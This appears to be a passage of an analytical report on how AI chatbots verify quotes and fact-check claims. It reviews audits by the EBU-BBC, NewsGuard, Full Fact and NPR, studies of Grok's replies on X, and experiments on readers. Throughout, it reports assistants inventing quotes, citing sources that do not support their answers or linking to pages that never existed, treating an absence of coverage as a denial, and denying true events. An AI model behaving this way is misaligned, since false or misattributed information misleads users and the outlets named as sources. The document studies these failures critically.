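Perplexity replaced almost every word that carries meaning and kept the figure. "Drastic" is milder than "savage", and compensation is only one form of mitigation. A search for Perplexity's exact wording would find nothing, so an assistant that stopped there would call the quote fabricated, although Graham had said nearly the same thing. A second search for her name and "£8,000" would probably have found the original. When a search for the exact phrase finds nothing, an assistant should search again for the details a paraphrase is least likely to change, such as a number, a name or a place.

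ChatGPT told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that President Volodymyr Zelensky had described Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States as "balanced and fair". The quote came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, and the article ChatGPT cited correctly attributed it to her. Checking only that the phrase appeared on the cited page would not have caught the error.

Chatbots can also omit a speaker's name when it matters. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on why Zelensky doesn't wear suits without mentioning that the person was a cousin of Vice President Vance. In another answer, it mixed direct quotes and paraphrases without quotation marks, so readers could not tell which words were the speakers' own.

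Under the toolkit's standard, a good quote has the exact words in the same order, is attributed correctly, and is presented as a verbatim quote. The clip of Senator Britt saying "America deserved 9/11" would meet all three criteria, because the toolkit covers missing context under a separate heading. Anyone who uses its quotation checklist to test quote verification therefore needs to add a check for context.

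### When silence becomes a denial

Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute. Perplexity correctly found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website, 1tv.ge, but then wrote, "Therefore, according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute."

The word "therefore" would be justified only if the site would almost certainly have covered a real event. A Georgian broadcaster has no reason to report everything that happens at an American rally. Suppose half of such stories are true and a search of the site would find 30% of the true ones. Finding nothing would then lower the chance that a story was true only from 50% to 41%. Even a complete archive would not have settled this case, because Musk's gesture was on video and people disagreed about what it meant.

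"According to 1tv.ge" is a second error, and arguably a worse one. GPB had published nothing on the subject, but Perplexity attributed to it a statement clearing Musk. A user could now quote GPB as the source of a denial it never made. An assistant could make the same error with a viral quote if it found no mention of a senator's remark on a news agency's site and wrote that, according to the agency, she never said it.

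Assistants also wrongly claimed that broadcasters had nothing on a subject. Perplexity said the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it. ChatGPT and Perplexity made similar false claims about Germany's ZDF. In GPB's case, Perplexity could have written "I found nothing about this on 1tv.ge" and then turned to outlets that had covered the rally, because the request was to use the broadcaster's material only "where possible".

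Gemini denied an event that had been in the news for months. Two astronauts had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they had not been, and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave RTP a very similar answer in Portuguese. Developers who train assistants to question false premises need cases like this one in their tests, because Gemini treated a true premise as the user's mistake.

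### Sources, refusals and the first BBC round

Sourcing was the most common significant problem journalists found in the EBU-BBC study, affecting 31% of answers. Gemini accounted for more than half of these cases. Its rate was 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made sourcing claims, such as "according to RTVE" (Spain's public broadcaster), that the user could not check or that its links contradicted. It told Canada's CBC that "CBC News reports highlight" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires, then listed five sources, none of them from CBC. The study suggests that Gemini may have mentioned the broadcaster's name because it was instructed to use the broadcaster's material. If so, the 72% overstates the problem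 for ordinary users, who rarely name the outlet they want, but people who ask "Did the BBC report that she said this?" would still be at risk of it.

The other assistants had milder versions of the same fault. Yle's journalists described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT nine sources for an answer about the Gulf of Mexico but used only three. One of the others was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all linked to pages that had never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such links to its site would think it had quietly removed an article.

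Assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions (0.5%) in the full set, which included local questions that some broadcasters added. In the BBC's first round, which used answers from December 2024, the rate was 3%, and 12 of the 13 refusals came from Gemini. A low refusal rate is good if the assistants can answer the questions or say what they don't know, but the graders complained that the assistants did neither reliably. One BBC journalist wrote that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". Ordinary test scoring rewards this behavior.

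In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance with samples of this size. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, so the technology may have improved more than this comparison suggests.

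The journalists graded how assistants had treated their own employers' work, and some of those employers are in dispute with AI companies. CBC/Radio-Canada, for instance, is among the media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. This could make a grader stricter about tone or context. It matters less for quotes, because anyone can compare the quoted words with the source.

In October 2025, EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a new round since. It still relied on the 2025 figures when it called for stricter rules on AI companies at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The BBC's table of versions lists GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini, so the 12% and the 72% describe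 the products as they were in mid-2025.

### Fewer refusals, more answers of both kinds

NewsGuard recorded a much larger fall in refusals. Its regular audit tests the leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading in the news. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three kinds of prompt: an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request that a propagandist might make. The third kind tests whether a chatbot will help spread a falsehood, which has little to do with checking quotes.

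NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. NewsGuard's press release (2025) adds a broader failure rate that also counts refusals. The debunk figures in the last row follow from that rate.

| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

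The headline covers only the first row. False answers rose by 17 points, but debunks also rose, by 14. Over the year, chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions about recent news. NewsGuard blames the extra errors on unreliable pages that the searches brought in. Answering more questions doesn't explain the whole increase, because the share of answers that repeated the false claim also rose, from 26% to 35%.

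Whether users were better off in 2024 or 2025 depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a debunk earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a false answer loses one point, the chatbots scored 33 per 100 replies in 2024 and 30 in 2025. If a false answer loses three points instead, the penalty that corresponds to a 75% confidence threshold, they scored −3 in 2024 and −40 in 2025. The larger penalty seems more appropriate for a fake quote on the eve of an election, and under it the older, more cautious chatbots did much better. But refusing is a poor way to be cautious when evidence is available. The chatbots could have avoided the penalty by reporting that they had found only one doubtful source.

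The doubling is less certain than it looks, because NewsGuard chose new claims for each audit and the results fluctuated. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) for July 2025 reports 20% false answers, 5% non-responses and 75% debunks. False answers would have risen by only two points from August 2024 if NewsGuard had ended its comparison in July. The broader failure rate was 40% in June, 25% in July and 35% in August. NewsGuard (2025) explained that accurate reporting on fast-moving events in June had often been scarce or late. The fall in non-responses is better supported, since July's 5% and the EBU's 0.5% are both low.

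NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time. This rate, from January 2026, is the latest NewsGuard has made public. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026 and distributes the results through a request form. When Euronews asked the companies about the August 2025 figures, none replied immediately.

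### Full Fact's before-and-after trial

NewsGuard asks only about false claims, and it asks about each one during the month when the claim is spreading. Full Fact controls the timing more tightly by asking before and after it publishes each fact check. The first answer shows what a chatbot can do before the fact check exists, and the second shows whether it finds and uses the fact check. Other coverage also appears between the two dates, so an improvement may not be due entirely to Full Fact's article, though some of the corrected answers cited it.

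Full Fact lists 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from afterwards. Five of the six are earlier mistakes that at least one model repeated, and the sixth is Grok's claim that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Most of the first 33 errors don't reappear, which suggests that the chatbots usually stopped making them, although Full Fact doesn't say whether it repeated every question.

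When Full Fact asked Grok whether Keir Starmer had banned Mamdani from the UK, Grok correctly answered that Starmer had not, but added the false "moral compass" quote from Mamdani unprompted. Checking only the verdict would have missed the false quote and Grok's later mistake about Mamdani's job. An assistant should hold any quotes it adds as background to the same standard as the quote it was asked about.

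Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a false claim that City of York Council had published statements saying that some people saw recent flag displays as "racist, exclusionary and rooted in imperialist history". A user who copied that into a post could have started a new viral quote falsely attributed to the council.

About five of the 39 entries concern what a person or public body said, including the AI-generated video of Starmer responding to criticism of his government. Most of the rest concern images and footage of events. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made the opposite mistake when it said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and it repeated this after Full Fact had published its check. The footage had a false caption, and an assistant has to judge the footage and the caption separately, as it does with a real quote under a misleading headline.

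Many entries on the list name more than one model. Counting each model's mistake separately gives 67 wrong answers: 26 from Grok, nine from ChatGPT and 32 from three Gemini models. Sixty of these date from before publication. If reporters had tested five claims a week on all five models for 22 weeks, they would have collected 550 first answers, and 60 errors would be a rate of 11%. With 20 claims a week, there would have been 2,200 answers and the rate would be 3%. Full Fact's count is consistent with either rate. Even if the total were known, the error rate would apply only to claims that Full Fact had found worth checking, which are harder than most of what people ask.

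Full Fact's description suggests that it put every question to both Grok and ChatGPT. If so, a rough comparison is possible without knowing how many questions there were, and Grok made nearly three times as many major errors as ChatGPT.

OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously but objected to two parts of the method. Full Fact had used the company's application programming interface (API), which lets developers connect their own software to a model, and OpenAI said this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. That objection is fair because an app can add search tools and instructions that a plain API request lacks, so Full Fact's figures should not be treated as the app's error rate. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. This could explain some of the visual mistakes, since a model that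 can't open a link can only guess what the picture shows. But it is a poor excuse for them, because the model could have replied that it couldn't see the image. It also has little bearing on the invented quotes, which the models produced on their own.

Google's complaint that the Gemini models were out of date is partly right. Two of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, were from an older generation and made 23 of the 32 Gemini mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's most recent generation, made the other nine.

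Google's second argument was that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when many of the fact checks were already online. Full Fact's trial shows how often models improve once a fact check is online. The retest is therefore good evidence that the website can use an existing fact check, but weak evidence of what it would have told a user on the first day. X did not respond to Full Fact. Full Fact has since published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its own benchmark.

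### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR and NewsGuard put the 30 questions from their July 2026 propaganda test to four search engines as well as the six chatbots. They included search engines because people who don't ask a chatbot about a viral post often use one, and search engines can fail too.

NPR called a chatbot's answer "muddled" if it met only some of the three conditions for a debunk, and a complete failure if it met none. NPR counted muddled answers as failures when it calculated that about three-quarters of answers debunked the false story. When it compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only answers that didn't challenge the false story at all as failures. A search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood.

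The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though the standard was lenient toward search engines. A results page passed if it had one accurate link at the bottom, even if the user would have clicked on a false one at the top. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, concluded that a chatbot with web access was a "good way for users to start to investigate these issues".

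The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. They debunked most of the stories but left them unchallenged more often than ordinary links did. Google's AI Overview usually debunked the stories correctly, while Microsoft Bing's summaries usually did not. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions and Google for all but three. A person who types "Did Vance really say this?" into a search box may therefore get a weaker answer than someone who asks the same company's chatbot.

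Caulfield also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it, which he says usually improves the answer. This request gives the chatbot no answer to agree with. When Jon Wiener instead told Gemini that it was wrong, it offered one false name after another. Caulfield's advice comes from his own experience, and NPR did not test it.

A Google spokesperson disputed the scoring, arguing that many of the "failed" responses had "provided useful context and links for people to learn more for themselves". Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France did include a warning, but only in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, said such a warning was better than none but did little good after a long run of disinformation.

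Wack has the better argument about quotes. Many people want only a yes or no, and a screenshot of an answer may show only its first few lines. If an assistant opens with "The remark comes from a speech the senator gave on Tuesday" and admits much later that it found no recording, the screenshot will look like confirmation. The doubt belongs in the first sentence, where it is harder to crop out. Google has a point about answers that open with a clear warning and then explain the claim badly. NPR put these answers in the same "muddled" category as Meta AI's, although they would mislead fewer people.

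Google also called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is true of questions about propaganda concerning a single monastery, but they are still a reasonable model for viral quotes, since each new fake is rare until it spreads. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results and encouraged users to review the sources. After NPR shared the failed queries, Bing no longer produced summaries for them. Google said it had also updated some responses. Such fixes help the next person who asks the same question, but they make it less useful for later tests. An auditor who repeated those 30 questions in 2027 would partly be measuring how the companies had responded to NPR's article.

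Anthropic and Meta replied in general terms about how they design their products for accuracy. OpenAI cited its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which includes an instruction to focus on evidence from reliable sources. NPR had found that Claude cited state-aligned media more often when it failed than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or there may have been fewer reliable reports on the stories it failed on.

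### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Date of answers | Questions | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | 30 common questions from audiences | Free consumer versions | 45% had a significant issue |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | Leading chatbots | Over 28% repeated the claim |
| Full Fact | From February 2026 | Claims its reporters were checking | API | 39 major errors |
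| NPR | July 2026 | Two questions on each of 15 false stories | Chatbots with web access | About 75% debunked |

Chatbot rankings depend on the questions and the scoring. In the EBU study, Gemini was the worst of four assistants, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, and Perplexity was the best, with 30%. Two months later, NewsGuard's August 2025 audit nearly reversed their order. The Decoder reports that Gemini repeated false claims about 17% of the time, the second-lowest rate of ten chatbots, while Perplexity did so almost half the time. Both results can be right, because Gemini was bad at showing where its information came from, which the EBU graded but NewsGuard's rates don't measure. Perplexity usually gave sources that supported its answers, but this doesn't help much when the source is a propaganda site. Someone checking quotes needs an assistant that both shows its sources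 and avoids repeating false claims, and neither ranking measures the two together.

The audits would also have marked Grok's first answer about Mamdani differently. Full Fact recorded a major error because of the invented quote. NPR looked at the central claim and did not check every sentence, so it would probably have counted the answer as a debunk. The EBU's graders would have marked the verdict as accurate and the quote as fabricated, and counted the answer among the 12%.

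Error rates also depend on whether an audit counts claims or whole answers. NPR cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. The EBU's 31% for sourcing is a share of whole answers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If every answer makes five claims, and each claim independently has a one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, 45% of answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. With ten claims per answer, the figure rises to 69%.

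Timing probably explains part of the gap between Full Fact's results and NPR's. Full Fact first asked its questions before its own check existed. NPR's stories had appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so by mid-July some had been public for seven months and the chatbots had more corrections to find. The products also differed, since Full Fact used an API and two older Gemini models. Newer models may also partly explain why NPR's results were better than the EBU's, but no audit changed only the model. Full Fact could separate the effects of timing and product by putting each new question to the API and the consumer apps on the same morning, before it publishes its article.

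## What people ask Grok on X, and what it answers

People on X usually question Grok by tagging it in a public reply beneath a post, and the bot answers in the same thread. Perplexity has run a similar bot there. Researchers can therefore collect users' real questions and the bots' answers without access to private chats, whereas journalists who audit chatbots choose the questions themselves.

### What users want

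Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. They made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

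Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a larger share of verification requests. They used a language model to label what users wanted in a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. Verification accounted for 17.8%, compared with 36.6% for general requests for information, 12.5% for debate and 9.9% for jokes. Language may explain part of the gap between this figure and the 7.6% from Renault and colleagues, since only 48.9% of the prompts in the *Asking Grok* sample were in English. If the total Renault and colleagues used covers every language, their 7.6% would be about 16% of the English interactions.

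Neither study has a category for quotes. *Asking Grok* would probably classify "Did she really say this?" as verification and "Where did she say this?" as a request for information.

"Is this true?" is also ambiguous when the post contains a quote, since the user may doubt either the attribution or the claim. Mike Rogers did make the false statement about Abdul El-Sayed, so replying only "true" or "false" would mislead some of the people who asked about it. Even a short reply should say both whether the quote is real and whether the claim is true.

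People often call on Grok to settle political disputes, according to *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which collected 182,707 public threads from March to October 2025. One user asked which of three Nigerian politicians it would choose on "Competence, Capacity, and Credibility", and Grok picked Peter Obi. No record can show that Obi is the best candidate in the way a recording could show whether he said a particular sentence. An assistant that answers both kinds of question in the same confident tone makes it harder for users to notice this difference.

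Most of these answers get few views. In the sample from *Asking Grok*, the median reply got 44 views and no likes. Migliarini and colleagues report an average of 39 likes per reply, which is compatible with a median of zero because a few very popular replies can raise an average a lot. A wrong answer about a quote will usually mislead one person, but it will occasionally mislead many.

### How many requests concern quotes

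Only Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give a figure for quotes. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". After dropping questions about deleted posts and about replies, they had 36,675 queries on 29,294 posts, and they recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of the queries. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label each dispute. Of the answered queries, 4.6% were about whether someone had said or written the quoted words, 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic, and 89.8% were about whether a claim was true.

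The 4.6% comes to about 1,400 queries. Since the sample was one in ten, X users probably asked Grok about quotes in this way about 14,000 times in two months, or roughly 240 times a day.

The real number of queries about quotes is probably higher. The four search phrases miss "did she say this?" and "is this quote real?", the most natural ways to ask. Each query also got only one label, so Claude could have put a screenshot of an invented post under images, or "The senator wants to abolish Medicare" under claims, even if the post went on to quote her. Human coders checked a sample of Claude's labels for Grok's verdicts, but the paper reports no such check of the quote labels.

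Nobody appears to have measured how accurately Grok answers these requests. Wack and Warren don't break down its verdicts by type of dispute, and none of the other studies separates quotes from other claims. Wack and Warren's public data include the labels for every query, so anyone could count how often Grok confirmed or rejected a quote. Measuring accuracy would take more work, because somebody would have to look for the primary record of each quote. A random sample of 200 quotes would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about seven percentage points, if the records could settle most cases.

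### Agreement with fact-checkers

The best evidence on requests in general comes from Renault and colleagues, who had professional fact-checkers rate a sample of 100 posts that users had asked about. The Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and the Perplexity bot agreed with them 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Among posts that both bots had rated, the bots agreed on 52.6%, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

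The gap between bots and people may be smaller than this. Wack and Warren cite a September 2026 version of the same paper, in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap is narrower in this version in large part because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less often on the larger sample.

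Grok's accuracy may be higher than its 57.9% agreement with fact-checkers, because fact-checkers also make mistakes. Suppose that every post has one correct rating, that fact-checkers are equally accurate, and that their mistakes are independent and evenly split between the two wrong ratings. If a fact-checker is right with probability a, two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)²/2. Setting this equal to their 59.3% agreement rate gives an a of about 75%. A bot that was always right would then agree with a fact-checker only about 75% of the time, and Grok's 57.9% would correspond to an accuracy of about 73%.

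That estimate could easily be too generous. Fact-checkers and bots read many of the same news reports, so they can make the same mistakes, which count as agreement. Some posts may also have no single correct rating, especially when the choice is between "false" and "uncertain". The comparison supports the modest conclusion that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker almost as often as another fact-checker did. Fact-checkers would probably agree more often about quotes, since a recording can settle what somebody said, but neither version of the paper is known to include a test of this.

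The versions of Grok that Renault and colleagues queried through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. Their agreement was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. This suggests that some of the bot's weakness comes from how X has set it up, and that X could improve it without a better model. For example, the public bot has to write a brief reply within minutes, and the wording of a hostile thread may influence it.

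Other explanations are less encouraging. The API versions may have been newer models. Researchers can also query an API long after the original conversation, when a search finds more reports, and Google's retest of Gemini for Full Fact had that advantage. The API made Grok look better than it did on X, but OpenAI had complained to Full Fact that API results are not typical of its app, which might suggest that they make a product look worse. An auditor therefore can't assume that the error goes in one direction.

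The logs are also relevant to accusations of bias. People who asked Grok for fact checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. The difference in ratings could reflect bias, a difference in the posts' accuracy, or both.

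### When the doubted post is accurate

The posts people ask Grok to verify are often accurate, at least by Grok's own judgement. Wack and Warren found that Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. In a database of 39 professional fact-checking organisations, only about 8% of verdicts were "true", because fact-checkers usually pick claims that look wrong.

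Grok's verdicts can be wrong, so the share of posts that were accurate may differ from 51.4%. As a check, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model with web search. Among the claims it could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, though both models could make the same mistake. If Grok called 20% of accurate posts false and 5% of inaccurate posts true, the real share of accurate posts would be 62%. If those error rates were reversed, it would be 42%, still far above 8%.

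The difference matters because an assistant's overall error rate depends on how many of the quotes people ask about are real. The table shows how an assistant would do on 1,000 quotes if it called 20% of real quotes fake and accepted 5% of fakes as real. The first case uses the proportions of real and fake quotes that fact-checkers publish, and the second uses equal numbers of each.

| | 8% real | 50% real |
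|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 62 | 125 |
| Share of "fake" verdicts that are wrong | 2% | 17% |
| Share of "real" verdicts that are wrong | 42% | 6% |

The assistant behaves the same way in both columns. On claims from a fact-checker's archive, its tendency to call real quotes fake has little effect on its results, so a developer could easily miss the problem. On a mixture closer to what people ask Grok, one "fake" verdict in six is wrong. The right mixture for quotes is unknown because the 51.4% figure covers all kinds of claims.

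### Why Community Notes can't confirm a quote

X also has Community Notes, a system for correcting posts in which volunteers write short notes about a post and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if enough people with different rating histories find it helpful. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 84.4% had no note of any kind, and only 3.3% displayed one.

Volunteers can also write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules prevent it from appearing under the post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them, even though raters marked them helpful more often than notes that flagged a post as misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X says it plans to change the rule eventually. In March 2022 it stopped assigning these notes a status because raters often said that the tweet didn't need a note. When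 it resumed later that year, it still didn't let them earn the "Helpful" status that a note needs for display. The raters' objection makes sense for an ordinary post, but it is less convincing when people have publicly asked whether the post is true.

Community Notes cannot be used to confirm that a senator really said something surprising. The absence of a correction is almost no evidence that a post is accurate. If we treat Grok's verdicts as correct, 98.4% of the accurate posts displayed no correction, but neither did 93.0% of the inaccurate ones. Seeing no correction should therefore raise the chance that a post is accurate only from 51% to 53%. A displayed correction is much more informative, since Grok judged about four in five of the posts that had one to be false.

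An assistant that searches for existing fact checks can often find one for a popular fake, but fact-checkers seldom publish a confirmation when a quote is real. When the assistant finds no fact check, it should consult the recording or transcript rather than treat the absence as a sign that the quote is genuine.

Corrections are also an imperfect standard for judging Grok. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites the first version of the Renault paper, in which the bots rated as true 21–28% of the posts that Community Notes labeled misleading. These ratings are not necessarily errors, because a post can be accurate and still mislead. Wack and Warren had a model read the 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true, and 37% of the notes did not dispute the post's main claim but, for example, objected to its framing or added missing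 context. The same could happen with a quote, as in the clip of Senator Katie Britt, where Grok could correctly confirm her words and a note could correctly label the clip misleading.

Some notes are wrong. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that cast doubt on a video of a No Kings protest in October. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a now-deleted tweet on it. NewsGuard and the BBC found that the video was from the protest.

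### Fast answers and their sources

Grok's great advantage is speed. Its median reply in early 2026 came 59 seconds after the question, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question about a post. Among posts that eventually displayed a note, only 5.7% did so before anyone asked Grok. In the 2025 data from *Asking Grok*, the median request to verify a post came six hours after it went up, when a search may find little reporting.

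An assistant that answers so early should often say that it can't tell yet, but Grok rarely did. Wack and Warren classed it as declining to answer, which includes saying that it can't verify a claim, on just 2.1% of posts, although another 20% got a mixed or noncommittal answer. The 2.1% is probably too low, since two human coders put six or seven of 100 sampled answers in that category and Claude put only one there. Even 7% seems low for breaking news, since "ambiguous" was still the right answer for a third of claims in the LiveFact test three days after the event.

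Grok's answers were also hard to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. A user who reads that "reports confirm" a quote can't tell which outlet to check or whether any of the reporters heard the speech.

When Grok does name a source, it can be a good one. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reviews Grok's use of Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February 2026, 147 times the next day, when the United States and Israel began striking Iran, and 214 times the day after. By 8 April, Grok had mentioned it 560 times in 17 languages.

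Many of those replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab. Some posts claimed that footage from the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly passed on this finding. A user with a genuine quote needs the same kind of confirmation that doubted material is real, which Community Notes can't provide.

The review counts mentions, so it doesn't show how often Grok was right. It leaves out every reply that should have mentioned Factnameh and didn't, and ASL19 says Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material. DFRLab's earlier *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verifications. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news but accepts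 that its assessments may be right more often than wrong overall.

Fact-checkers can make their work easier for assistants to find by allowing AI crawlers on their sites. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they block these crawlers and 22.6% didn't know whether they do. An organisation may have good commercial reasons for blocking them, but an assistant may then be unable to read its check of a fake quote and could rely instead on the posts that spread the quote.

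People may already be replacing Community Notes with Grok. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how active Community Notes would have been without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch on X, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Other changes at X could have contributed, and Renault and colleagues, who saw a similar drop, say that their data don't show what caused it. If Grok caused the drop, users are replacing notes that several people must agree on with faster answers that nobody has reviewed.

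### What the logs leave out

Some people who ask Grok in public only want to mock the poster in front of an audience. Claude labelled 24.4% of the queries in Wack and Warren's sample as rhetorical or not really requests for verification. Leaving those out raised the share of posts judged true only slightly, to 53.2%. But someone who privately asks ChatGPT about a screenshot from a relative may ask about different quotes, word the question differently, and give more context. Public logs from X don't include such conversations.

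By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts in the original sample had been deleted, made private or removed. If people delete fake quotes more often than real ones, the surviving posts will overstate how often the quotes users doubt are real. Migliarini and colleagues similarly note that X may have removed Grok's worst replies before anyone could collect them. Their sample also misses questions that Grok never answered, because they built it from Grok's replies.

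A log records what the bot wrote, but not the correct answer or whether the user believed the bot. Renault and colleagues examined belief in a separate survey experiment. They counted more than 1.5 million requests in the September 2026 version, but professional fact-checkers had rated the posts behind only a tiny fraction of them. That sample has 188 posts, and would include only about nine disputed quotes if they made up the same 4.6% share.

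## Experiments on people who read AI fact checks

Researchers measure how AI fact checks affect belief by showing people true and false claims and giving them an AI's assessment. They then compare these people's beliefs with their earlier answers or with the beliefs of people who didn't see the assessment. Nearly all of these experiments used news headlines or general questions, so conclusions about quotes are partly inference.

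### What a verdict does to belief

The best-known experiment is now mostly out of date because it used ChatGPT 3.5 without web search in March 2023. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's assessments, some could choose whether to see them, and some saw fact checks written by a person.

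The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. The human fact checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's assessments lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, a change small enough to be due to chance.

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false, and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as wrong, which puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, but 21 of its 25 definite verdicts (84%) were right. Its main weakness was that it seldom confirmed headlines. The human fact checks helped mostly by confirming true headlines, which raised belief in them by 16 points, while belief in false headlines hardly changed.

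The comparison with human fact checks put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. The human fact checks were always correct, opened with a plain verdict and described the publisher's reputation. Participants who saw them also gave their answers about a year after the other participants. Accuracy and format may explain more of the gap than who wrote the text.

ChatGPT's fact checks made readers' beliefs less accurate in two situations. Belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it said it was unsure. The six headlines involved account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment. The 9-point rise is uncertain because it comes from only two headlines and has a margin of error running from 2 to 16 points.

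Chatbots with web search later helped readers much more. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans questioned live GPT-5.1 chatbots about recent political headlines. Each answer had to open with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite at least three sources. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version and the type of headline. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. The table shows the average change in trust in the first study (412 people) and the second (293 people).

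| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93, +1.09 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

There was no control group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may come from answering twice. But that effect can't explain why trust rose after a "True" verdict and fell after a "False" one.

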